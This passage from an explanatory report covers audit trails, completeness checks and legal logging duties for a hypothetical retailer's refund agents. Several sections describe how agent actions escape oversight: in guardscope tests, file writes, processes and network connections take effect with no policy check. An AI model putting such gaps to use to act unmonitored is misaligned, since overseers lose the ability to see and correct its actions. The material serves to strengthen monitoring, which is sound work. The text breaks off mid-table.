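*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small open-source library that writes a hash-chained log. Its checking function recalculates the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. The log combines technical events, such as training runs and deployments, with people's decisions, such as who approved a model and under what conditions. The retailer's auditor could use it to find out who approved the model behind the payments agents, but as Nian and colleagues note, it does not cover individual tool calls, retries or hand-offs between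 agents.

Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but give no measurements. They also write that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has shortened the log, but this doesn't reveal whether entries were removed from the end unless the auditor has the last hash from another source.

The Flight Recorder does cover agents' actions, and it adds little computing time or storage. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. For the retailer, this comes to about half a second of computing time a day and 1.9 GB of storage a year. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch. Aegis, which signs its entries as well as chaining them, has a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, but that includes checking the action.

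Most of these measurements come from artificial workloads on a single computer, so the overhead may be higher in real use. Even so, the retailer will probably spend more on managing keys and arranging for someone to check the log than on computing.

### Personal data and passwords in the log

The refund log contains names, complaints and photographs, and could easily pick up passwords. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that an audit log gathers a company's most heavily regulated data in the part of the system that is hardest to change. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their data, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. Logging also counts as data processing under the GDPR. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022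 for keeping too much information about erasure requests in its logs.

Passwords should never enter the log. In Kodathala's system, an agent refers to a password by a name such as "payment key", and the separate machine inserts the real password only after it has approved the call. The agent's request can then go into the log without revealing the password.

The simplest way to handle personal data is to redact it before the software calculates the hash, because removing it afterwards would look like tampering. Redaction is permanent, so the retailer first has to check which rules depend on the data. For example, enforcing the ban on employees approving their own refunds requires the customer's identity.

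The software can also store a hash instead of the content, as *Mandato* does for sensitive arguments. If the retailer later produces the customer's email address, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the log. However, a value stored as a plain hash is easy to find when there are few possibilities. There are only 20,000 possible refunds of up to €200, counted in cents, so a computer could hash them all and find the match almost instantly. The software should add a long random number to each value before hashing it, and store that number separately.

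A third option is to encrypt the content and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. This also works for backups that the retailer can't edit. Kodathala's hashes cover a digest of the content rather than the encrypted text, so the system can delete the encrypted text without breaking the chain. It records the deletion as a new entry.

How the system generates its keys affects what it can erase. The Flight Recorder derives the key for each event from a key for the whole batch. An auditor given the keys to three events in a batch of 100 can read only those three. But deleting one event's key doesn't make the event unreadable while the batch key exists, because the system can derive it again. The retailer would do better with an independent key for each customer.

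Copies and summaries need the same treatment. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) examines this problem in agents' memories, where a summary may have to go if any message behind it does. If people have a share p of all messages erased, a summary based on f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ.

With 1% of messages erased, a summary of four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while a summary of 200 has only 13%. The retailer's agents should therefore summarise each request separately.

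When old entries expire, the retailer can delete them and still prove that it kept the important ones. Crosby and Wallach add labels such as "keep" to the Merkle tree and include them in its hashes. The retailer could then delete old order lookups, keep the hashes of the deleted branches and prove that no refund or veto was among them. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted 98% of a log's events, which reduced its tree to 2.3% of its original size.

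| Method | What a later auditor can still check | What the auditor can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before writing | The remaining fields | Any rule that needs the removed data |
| Hash in place of content | Whether a value someone produces is the original | The content, if nobody has kept a copy |
| Destroying the key | That the entry existed, and any fields left unencrypted | Anything in the encrypted part |
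| Deletion with proof | That no entry marked "keep" is missing | The content of the deleted entries |

Whether destroying a key counts as erasure is partly a legal question. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists key destruction as a way to sanitise data. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more cautious because, under the GDPR, the answer depends on the jurisdiction, retention rules and whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person. An auditor also has to trust that nobody copied the key before it was destroyed.

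For the mixer refund, the retailer could leave the order number, the amounts, the results of the rules and the approver's name readable, and encrypt the complaint and photographs with the customer's key. If the customer later asked for erasure and the retailer destroyed the key, an auditor could still confirm that an employee had approved €260 before the payment went out, but could no longer check whether the photographs showed a broken motor housing. The order number would still identify the customer as long as the order database contained their name.

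## Finding the actions that the records miss

Suppose the retailer's log database crashes at 11:20 a.m. and loses its last few seconds of entries, including the record of a €60 refund that has already gone out. After the restart, every remaining hash and signature is valid, so an auditor who reads the log has no reason to ask about the refund.

In five runs, Shaw deliberately caused this failure by killing the database, which confirmed entries before they had reached the disk. Afterwards, the log was missing seven decisions that client programs had already received, at least one from each run, yet the hash chain was valid every time. Shaw found the losses only because the clients had kept their own list of the decisions they received.

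### Why a log can't prove that it is complete

A log contains only what reached the program that writes it. If an action bypassed that program, or its entry got lost on the way, the log looks the same as if the action had never happened.

Zhao proves that the two-case argument about missing fields also applies to missing entries. A month in which every refund obeyed the rules produces the same log as a month with the same refunds plus one that broke a rule and left no entry, so no method that reads only the log can tell the two apart. Signatures and published hashes don't help, because they are also the same.

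A claim about many actions is easier to refute than to confirm. If the approval log is complete, one refund above €200 with no logged approval refutes the claim that an employee approved every such refund. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs a source that would reveal any refund missing from the records and that neither the agents nor the team running them can write to.

### Where actions go unrecorded

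The program that runs an agent can write files or open network connections without making a tool call, so a log of tool calls has no entry for these operations. The log can also miss work that starts with a tool call but continues after the request has ended. If a tool started an overnight job to retry failed payments, the log might contain the start of the job but none of the payments.

Sub-agents can have their own settings. If the coordinator started a sub-agent that didn't inherit its logging configuration, the log would show that the coordinator had delegated a task but not what the sub-agent did.

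When a task crosses into another organisation's systems, each party has only part of the record. If the courier's claims agent handles half of a complaint, the retailer has no entries for that half. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. The retailer operates that layer in the refund system.

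People and programs also copy agents' output without the data that shows where it came from. Nian and colleagues point out that such output routinely ends up in reports, emails and ticketing systems. If an employee pastes the records agent's summary into a ticket, a later reader can't tell which agent wrote it or which order data it used.

Ordinary software can leave gaps in its records even when nobody interferes with it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that it had dropped replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs. Everything in the records of those runs was true, but nothing showed that replies were missing. The equivalent in the refund system would be a log that left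 out the vetoes.

It isn't clear how common such gaps are. Nian and colleagues offer indirect evidence from six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. Their group's scanner, Agent Audit, reported 617 security findings in the source code, 269 of them critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it. The researchers argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan didn't measure logging, and its counts may include many false alarms. When a later version of Agent Audit scanned another project, OpenClaw, automatic sorting classed 615 of the 680 raw findings as probable false alarms.

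### Measuring what a check covers

A more direct method is to run known actions and watch them from outside. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, identified 15 kinds of path by which a model's decision can take effect, and eight placements for a check, including no check at all. They worked out which paths each placement should cover, then tested all eight. An independent sensor in the operating system recorded what happened. An action counted as checked if it went through the control, and as prevented if something other than the policy, such as a network barrier, blocked it. All other actions counted as bypassed.

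The table shows their analysis for five placements. It leaves out paths whose coverage depends on how a particular system is set up.

| Where the check sits | Kinds of path covered, out of 15 | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway in front of all tool servers | 3 | The full request |
| Inside the program that runs the agent | 5 | Tool, arguments and session |
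| Inside that program, plus a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Operating system | 13 | File names, network addresses and the history of each process |

The test used 15 scripted actions, seven of which were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials. With a check inside the agent's program and a gateway in front of its tools, all seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy check. The gateway added detail about each tool call but did not cover any other way for the agent to act.

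The operating-system control, a program called ActPlane, checked seven of the 15 actions, none of them tool calls. From its position it could in principle check far more, but such a control responds only to the types of event its developers chose to cover. It also has less information about what an action means. It could detect a connection to the payment company, but not whether the refund was for €60 or €600. Since all the runs used the same 15 actions, ActPlane and the combined placement would together have checked 14 of them.

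These results come from limited testing. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 kinds of path, so most of the table is based on analysis alone. Toyoda and colleagues replayed fixed actions through one agent at a time, without a live model. They argue that a developer can put the same control on every agent in a larger system, but they didn't test hand-offs between agents. An action also counts as "checked" if it reached a control, even if the control made the wrong decision.

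### Testing the retailer's own records

The retailer can test its log by planting actions whose correct entries it already knows. One should be an action that the policy must deny. Toyoda and colleagues start every run with such an action and continue only once the control has refused it and the refusal appears in its records. Otherwise, a control that had started but wasn't yet applying its policy would distort the results.

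Each morning, for example, a test customer could ask for a €240 refund on a test order. The software should veto the payments agent's proposal, the log should contain the veto, and the payment service should show no payment. The check has failed if the money moves despite a logged veto, and the record has failed if the money doesn't move but the log has no veto.

Planted actions can also put a rough limit on how much is missing. If each action has a chance p of leaving no entry, the chance that all n planted actions appear in the log is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

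p ≈ 3/n.

If the retailer plants 20 test actions a day for 30 days and finds all 600 in the log, it can be about 95% confident that the log misses no more than 0.5% of actions. At 10,000 actions a day, that could still be 50 missing actions a day.

The formula also assumes that entries go missing independently, but crashes remove them in groups. In Shaw's main experiment, the system stored each decision safely before answering. None of its 125,112 answers was missing from the log, although Shaw deliberately caused 13 kinds of failure. The formula would put the loss rate below about 1 in 40,000. Shaw rejects that estimate because the risk is concentrated around failures, and the experiment included only five failures of most kinds. The retailer should therefore run planted refunds on a test copy of the system while cutting off the database or filling the disk.

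The retailer should also test the comparison by removing a few entries from the copy and confirming that the comparison finds them. Storing each decision before answering slows a system down, but even on a laptop, Shaw's system handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation, while the retailer averages about one every nine seconds.

Numbering helps to find records lost between tests. If the checking software gives each proposed action the next number before doing anything else, a jump from 5,310 to 5,312 shows that an entry is missing. As with a hash chain, the retailer has to keep the latest number somewhere else to notice missing entries at the end of the log. Numbers also don't cover actions that never reached the checking software. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reports simulations of a method that estimates the total from the surviving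 numbers. Its 95% ranges contained the true total about 94% of the time when records went missing one by one, but almost never when one action in 20 took no number.

Markers for the start and end of each phase, such as staff approval, can help explain a missing entry. Suppose a €260 refund that needed approval has no approval entry. If the log contains "approval requested" but no matching end marker, the process stopped halfway or the result was lost. If it contains "approval not required", the software applied the wrong rule. If it contains neither, the cause remains unclear. Nian and colleagues suggest that such markers may be necessary but treat the problem as open.

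A similar marker can cover periods when the check is down. The retailer lets order lookups continue during an outage, so each one should leave an entry recording that it ran without a check. In the system Shaw tested, the client program writes this entry to its own disk before the call proceeds. During one type of failure, 65 calls had both this entry and a normal decision, because the answer arrived after the client had stopped waiting. Anyone counting checked and unchecked actions separately would count those calls twice.

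### One day of refunds and the bank statement

For refunds, the retailer has a good independent source, because the bank records money leaving the account whatever the agents' log contains. Suppose the log for the day of the crash and the bank statement each list 412 paid refunds. Although the totals are equal, only 408 refunds appear in both lists when the retailer matches them by payment reference.

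| Refunds | In the log | On the statement | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | Yes | Yes | The references and amounts match |
| 3 | Yes | No | Sent late in the evening; on the next day's statement |
| 1 | Yes | No | The bank rejected it after the payment service had confirmed it |
| 2 | No | Yes | Sent the previous evening and logged that day |
| 1 | No | Yes | An employee paid it by hand |
| 1 | No | Yes | Lost in the crash at 11:20 |

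The retailer has to check the log against the statement and the statement against the log. The first check finds the refund that never reached the customer, and the retailer has to add a new entry to correct its recorded outcome. The second finds the lost entry and the manual payment. The agents issued 413 refunds that day and the log contains 412, so its coverage of refunds is 99.8%.

The lost refund probably wasn't the only missing entry. Refunds make up about 4% of the day's 10,000 actions, so if the crash removed all types of entry at the same rate, one lost refund suggests roughly 24 lost entries. One case is too few for a precise estimate, but it is a good reason to check everything that happened around 11:20. The retailer should record the lost refund in a new entry that gives the date of discovery and its source, so that nobody mistakes it for an original record.

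The statement can't show who made a payment if employees and agents share an account with the payment service. Zhao illustrates this problem with a hypothetical agent. Its signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent or a person may have sent the fourth email, and an auditor can't say whether the agent broke the rules until another record identifies the sender. The retailer should therefore give the payments agents their own account.

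The retailer can check messages to customers against the mail provider's delivery list, and lookups against the order database's access log. Vetoes are harder to check because a blocked refund doesn't appear in the bank's records. But each proposed refund begins as output from a language model, so the retailer could check that every `issue_refund` call in the model provider's stored copies of that output has a verdict in the retailer's log.

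The best source is usually the one closest to the action's effect. In one test, Dai and colleagues had the software change a failed program test into a pass before the model read the result. The agent's log and an outside copy of the model's messages both recorded the false pass, but a separate record of how each process ended revealed it in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

### Estimating what every source missed

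Sometimes every available source is incomplete. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose the agents' log and the mail provider's list have both lost some of the day's messages to customers. If m messages appear in both, a only in the log and b only in the provider's list, the number missing from both is about

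ab/m.

Suppose 900 messages are in both the log and the provider's list, 60 are only in the log and 30 are only in the list. The log contains 900 of the provider's 930 messages, or about 97%. If it also contains 97% of the messages missing from the provider's list, there must be about 62 of those. The log has 60, so about 2 are missing from both records. The calculation is 60 × 30 / 900 = 2, which brings the estimated total to 992.

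Theodoro tested this method by replaying recorded agent sessions while shutting down parts of the logging system. The method compared the surviving logs with the state of the data at the end of each run. Its 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300, or 90%.

The method works only if the sources lose entries independently. When Theodoro left out the final data and used two logs that had failed in the same outage, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The method also fails without warning. In one simulation, actions that left no trace in the final data were a fifth more likely to drop out of the logs. The range was barely wider than before, but it contained the true number only 19% of the time. The retailer would have to establish from the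 design of its systems that the agents' log and the provider's list don't share a cause of failure. Even then, the method would produce only a number and couldn't identify the missing messages.

### Recovering information when the log is gone

If the retailer lost a whole day's log, it could recover the refunds from its bank statement and might be able to get the messages from its mail provider. The reasons for each veto and the policy version in force would be lost unless another system had stored them. As Nian and colleagues note, signing a reconstructed log protects it only from then on and can't show that its contents were unaltered before it was signed.

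Text can carry some evidence of which agent wrote it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes implicit execution tracing, in which each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor who has the keys can test each stretch of the finished text against every key and estimate where one agent stopped and another began.

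Nian and colleagues, who helped develop the method, report that in tests with four to six agents it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens, the short pieces of text that models generate, to the right agent. In a harder test, which removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the harder result is useful only if the test required more than choosing an agent for each passage. The other methods scored well below chance, which suggests that it did.

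Suppose a reply promises a customer €600 instead of €60, and only the email survives. Tracing might show whether the coordinator wrote that sentence or copied it from the records agent's summary, but not which order the records agent looked up, whether a check vetoed the refund or whether anyone approved it. The retailer would also have to set up the keys before the agents wrote anything, which requires control over how the model chooses its words. In the tests, nobody deliberately tried to remove the pattern.

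## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Whether the law requires the retailer to keep decision records depends mainly on the kind of decisions its agents make, not on how freely they act. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires logging and human oversight only for high-risk systems, and a shop's refund system is probably not one. These requirements are still a useful benchmark, and a small change in what the agents do could make them binding.

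### When an agent system counts as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used. The first category covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, if the EU product laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions on public benefits.

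Whether the same four agents count as high-risk could therefore depend on how they are used. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, part of its help desk for the Act, describes AI that determines whether authorities grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. If a city used the retailer's software to pay out housing benefit, the system would be high-risk, whereas refunds for kettles are not on the list of high-risk uses.

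This test does not depend on autonomy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, does mention agentic AI, but in a list of codes that show which technologies an outside assessor is competent to examine.

Adding a function to a system can change its classification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the provider's stated purpose is the main criterion, and a single high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk, as the law firm William Fry explains in *High Risk AI in Financial Services*. If the coordinator also decided which customers could pay in instalments, it would be assessing their creditworthiness, and the refund functions would become high-risk too. Annex III also covers AI that evaluates workers, so a model that rated the reviewers could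 fall under the Act, although counting how many refunds each employee rejects needs no AI. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), so the final wording may differ.

A provider can also argue that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, but it must then document that assessment before release and register the system.

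### When the duties begin

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment published in the Official Journal on 24 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. They did not change the articles on logging, log retention and oversight.

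A high-risk system already in service on the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents may soon lose this exemption, because developers often replace the underlying model or add tools. The amendment's recitals do not specify whether either change counts as significant.

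### Logging and human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events to be recorded are those that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system's performance after release, and monitor its operation.

The article specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified it. Providers of all other systems must decide which fields to log. A vetoed payment is arguably an event relevant to risk, but the article does not mention refusals, reasons or policy versions.

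The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop with a stop button or similar procedure. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but sets no test for it. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, although two people must normally confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it.

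An interruption would come too late to stop a refund, so a system that met this duty in substance would have to hold risky payments before sending them. If the stop button shut down all four agents and the software around them at once, a payment could be on its way to the bank without the log recording its outcome or the customer receiving a message. A safer stop would block new tool calls at the enforcement point but let ordinary software finish recording the payments already sent.

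The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A retailer that built and used its own agents would be both. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

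### How long to keep the logs

Providers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. In both cases, the period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it.

A retailer would often need to keep records for longer than six months. EU law generally makes sellers liable for faults that appear within two years of delivery, so a dispute about the food mixer could begin after the retailer had deleted the record of its refund. The retailer could keep records of refunds, vetoes and approvals until such claims expire, and delete those of routine order lookups sooner.

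The duty covers only logs the company controls. If an outside firm ran the agents and kept their logs, the company might have little to preserve. IMDA recommends asking such suppliers for logs of tool calls and access history. If they can't provide them, it recommends choosing another product or giving the agent less sensitive data.

The words "automatically generated by that high-risk AI system" leave another gap. In the mixer example, the staff queue recorded the employee's approval. If a court treated the queue as separate software, the duty might not cover that entry, which is the most important one in the record.

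### Reporting serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer became aware of the incident.

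Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, which covers the Commission's draft guidance from September 2025. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

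The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains the reporting duty, so the duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and systems in service before then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. So in practice, the reporting duty seems to start when the other duties do.

The leak of neighbours' addresses might be a serious incident if the system were high-risk, but a wrong refund of €180 would not be. Whether or not the system were high-risk, the GDPR would usually require the retailer to notify the data protection authority of the leak within 72 hours. The retailer would need a record of each search and its results to identify whose addresses had leaked.

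### The logging standards

The AI Act leaves most technical detail to standards. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on AI system logging, sets out common logging capabilities and requirements, along with a shared information model for representing events in a log. In 2025 it reached the draft international standard stage, when national standards bodies vote on the text. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight and directly supports the AI Act.

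Neither document creates a legal duty. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but only once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference. Following a draft may be good practice, but it doesn't create that presumption. Late standards were still among the lawmakers' reasons for the postponement in July 2026, so a retailer designing its log should check the current status of both documents before choosing a format.

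### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework addresses agents directly, whatever their use, but it is guidance, not law. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework first recommends designing systems to contain risk, with limits that software enforces. Where a limit is less reliable, it recommends adding monitoring or human review. It also recommends having a procedure for taking a malfunctioning agent offline.

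IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and at any other points users choose. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments. It also accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale, and elsewhere gives the example of requiring approval for payments above a set amount. The retailer's €200 limit works this way. Approving every refund, as a literal reading of the recommendation would require, would take staff more than 20 hours a day, at three minutes for each of about 410 refunds.

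Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification before a person approves or rejects them. If nobody is available to approve an action, or no approval policy covers it, the software should deny it by default. IMDA also treats a low rate of human overrides as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and very short response times as a possible sign of fatigue or automation bias.

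The advice is to decide what logs are for before designing them, because intervening in real time requires different data from debugging failures. Organisations should give priority to logging payments and database changes. The log should trace each step and the exchanges between agents, and nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. Every agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The organisation should also record each delegation of authority and whether an agent acted independently or for a particular person. The two payments agents therefore shouldn't share an account name, even though their permissions are identical.

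### NIST's work on identity and delegation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, consists mostly of questions. One is how agents can log their actions and intent so that others can verify the log and detect tampering. Others are how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can credibly deny having taken or authorised an action, and how to trace an agent's action back to a person's authorisation.

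The €260 mixer refund shows why this is difficult. The staff queue recorded that S. Moreau approved it. If the queue signs every entry with the company's key, the signature proves that the entry came from the queue, but Moreau could still claim a colleague used the account. If Moreau signed the order and amount with a key that only Moreau controls, the approval would be much harder to deny.

The proposed project would link agents' actions to their identities and to the users they act for, and track where prompts and data came from. It would build on OAuth, OpenID Connect and other existing standards, including SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which helps organisations create and withdraw accounts across several systems. The planned result is a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. Separately, NIST's Center for AI Standards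 and Innovation requested information in January 2026 for guidelines on securing agents.

### The refund system's veto record against these texts

The table compares the retailer's record with the AI Act's articles on logging, oversight and retention, and with the two guidance documents. The AI Act column applies only if the system is high-risk.

| Part of the record | EU AI Act | IMDA | NIST concept paper |
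|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action and its arguments | Required only as far as relevant to risk or monitoring | Advises tracing each step; does not specify arguments | Asks how to log actions and intent |
| Facts the check used | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Proposes tracking data sources |
| Policy version and result of each rule | Not mentioned | Advises version control, but not as part of the log | Not mentioned |
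| The veto itself | Not mentioned | Advises alerts for attempted unauthorised access; one example logs blocked actions | Not mentioned |
| Person who decided | Required for remote biometric identification only | Implied by tracking reviewers' decisions | Asks how to link actions to a person's authorisation |
| Reason for the decision | Not mentioned | Suggests a written justification for high-risk actions | Not mentioned |
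| Delegation chain | Not mentioned | Advised | Asks how to handle it |
| Protection from alteration | Not mentioned | Advised | Asks how to achieve it |
| Retention | At least six months | No period | No period |

The AI Act doesn't require any of these fields for the refund system as it stands. The retailer's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If the system were high-risk, the retailer would have to have an automatic log and retain it, but could choose most of its contents.

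None of the three texts calls for a record of what the employee saw before approving a refund or of the result of each rule check, although these are among the most useful fields. The texts also give no way to measure coverage, although IMDA says audit trails should be complete.

The AI Act lets people ask a deployer to explain certain decisions based on Annex III systems if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A deployer that had stored no reasons would struggle to answer such a request.

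### Accountability or paperwork

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Such logs miss unclear roles, poor hand-offs and weak oversight, which cause many serious failures. The paper proposes recording when authority changes hands, when a person checks the work and who owns the final decision. On this reading, Article 12 would require much of the retailer's veto record for a high-risk system.

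Article 12 gives some support to this view because it requires logs that help people monitor the system. But it explicitly requires logs to identify human reviewers only for biometric systems. A company could reasonably argue that lawmakers would have extended this requirement to other systems if they had wanted it to apply more widely.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, one of the paper's cases, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars. No AI logging law was involved, and the customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. When a hidden check blocks a refund, the customer has no such screenshot, so the company's own record matters far more.

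Critics who expect the rules to produce paperwork can cite *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. It reports that teams often present an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It says they should instead be able to show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The European Parliament and Council described compliance as more burdensome than expected. Among other changes, they clarified that companies need not guarantee any particular level of AI literacy among their staff.

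Reporting even good indicators can become a formality. The retailer could report its override rate every month without planting test requests to check whether staff were paying attention.

The best argument for record-keeping duties is that nobody can create missing evidence afterwards. Even a weak log is more useful when outsiders can demand it. Under the amended EU AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a company's documentation in machine-readable form through the market surveillance authority. The Commission's AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for incomplete or misleading answers. These fines deter companies from hiding records but do little about logs that left out too much when they were made.

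What the retailer has to prove therefore depends on what inspectors ask for. Two documents are enough if they request only the logging policy and the names of the reviewers. But if inspectors pick a week, take every refund above €200 from the bank statement and ask for the matching approvals, the retailer has to show that its oversight took place.

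## Using the records to explain failures and revise the limits

Three weeks after the coffee machine refund, an accountant notices that the retailer paid €180 twice on one order. The retailer did not yet limit refunds to one per order. It now has to find out how the money left without a person's approval and decide what to change.

### Working back from a bad refund

The retailer should save the evidence before it fixes anything. For a leaked password, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises stopping the task, revoking the password and preserving the transcript and log entries, and only then cleaning up. The retailer would likewise exempt the entries for this order from routine deletion. The investigation then has five steps:

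1. **Fix the time window.** For the events, it runs from the customer's message to the second payment. For the system's settings, it goes back to the last change of model, instructions, tools or policy. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping change logs because a recent update may have introduced the fault.
2. **Rebuild the order of events.** The links between entries are more reliable for this than clock times, and the bank statement can reveal missing payments.
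3. **Find the first step that made the bad outcome likely.** Here the likely candidate is the coordinator's decision to split the refund.
4. **Trace who authorised it.** The delegation chain leads from the payments agents through the coordinator to the manager. The investigator also needs the name of whoever approved the policy version in force.
5. **Ask which check should have stopped it.** A rule may have been missing, may not have run or may have received the wrong facts. In this case no rule added up the refunds on one order.

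The last three steps need more than a list of events. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reconstructing what happened from reconstructing the state of the system at the time, including its active instructions, model version, permissions and controls. Without a record of that state, the retailer could establish that two payments went out but not whether they broke a rule.

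The retailer can test its answer to the third step by rerunning the request on a test copy, with several runs from each of four starting points. The results might look like this:

| Rerun starts after | Runs that paid €360 without approval |
|---|---|
| The customer's complaint | 1 of 20 |
| The veto of the full refund | 6 of 20 |
| The coordinator's decision to split it | 19 of 20 |
| The first €180 payment | 20 of 20 |

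The biggest increase comes with the split. The smaller one after the veto could be due to chance, but if more runs confirm it, the retailer should also rewrite the error message the coordinator receives.

### Research on finding the agent and the step

Developers of multi-agent systems trace failures to their causes by hand, which is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems that tried to answer research questions using web browsers, files and other tools. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

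The labels mark the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If τ is the failed run, τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the decisive error is the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It was best at identifying the agent responsible for a failure when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy. It was best at identifying the step where the failure originated when it read the log one step at a time, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with an average of about 12% for random guessing. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy at identifying the step fell to almost zero.

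Those logs contained what each agent wrote but not what it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that without the inputs, at least 21% of the cases cannot be attributed reliably. Their collection, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs, outputs and settings, and lets the investigating program rerun the system.

| Collection | What the model had | Right agent | Right step |
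|---|---|---|---|
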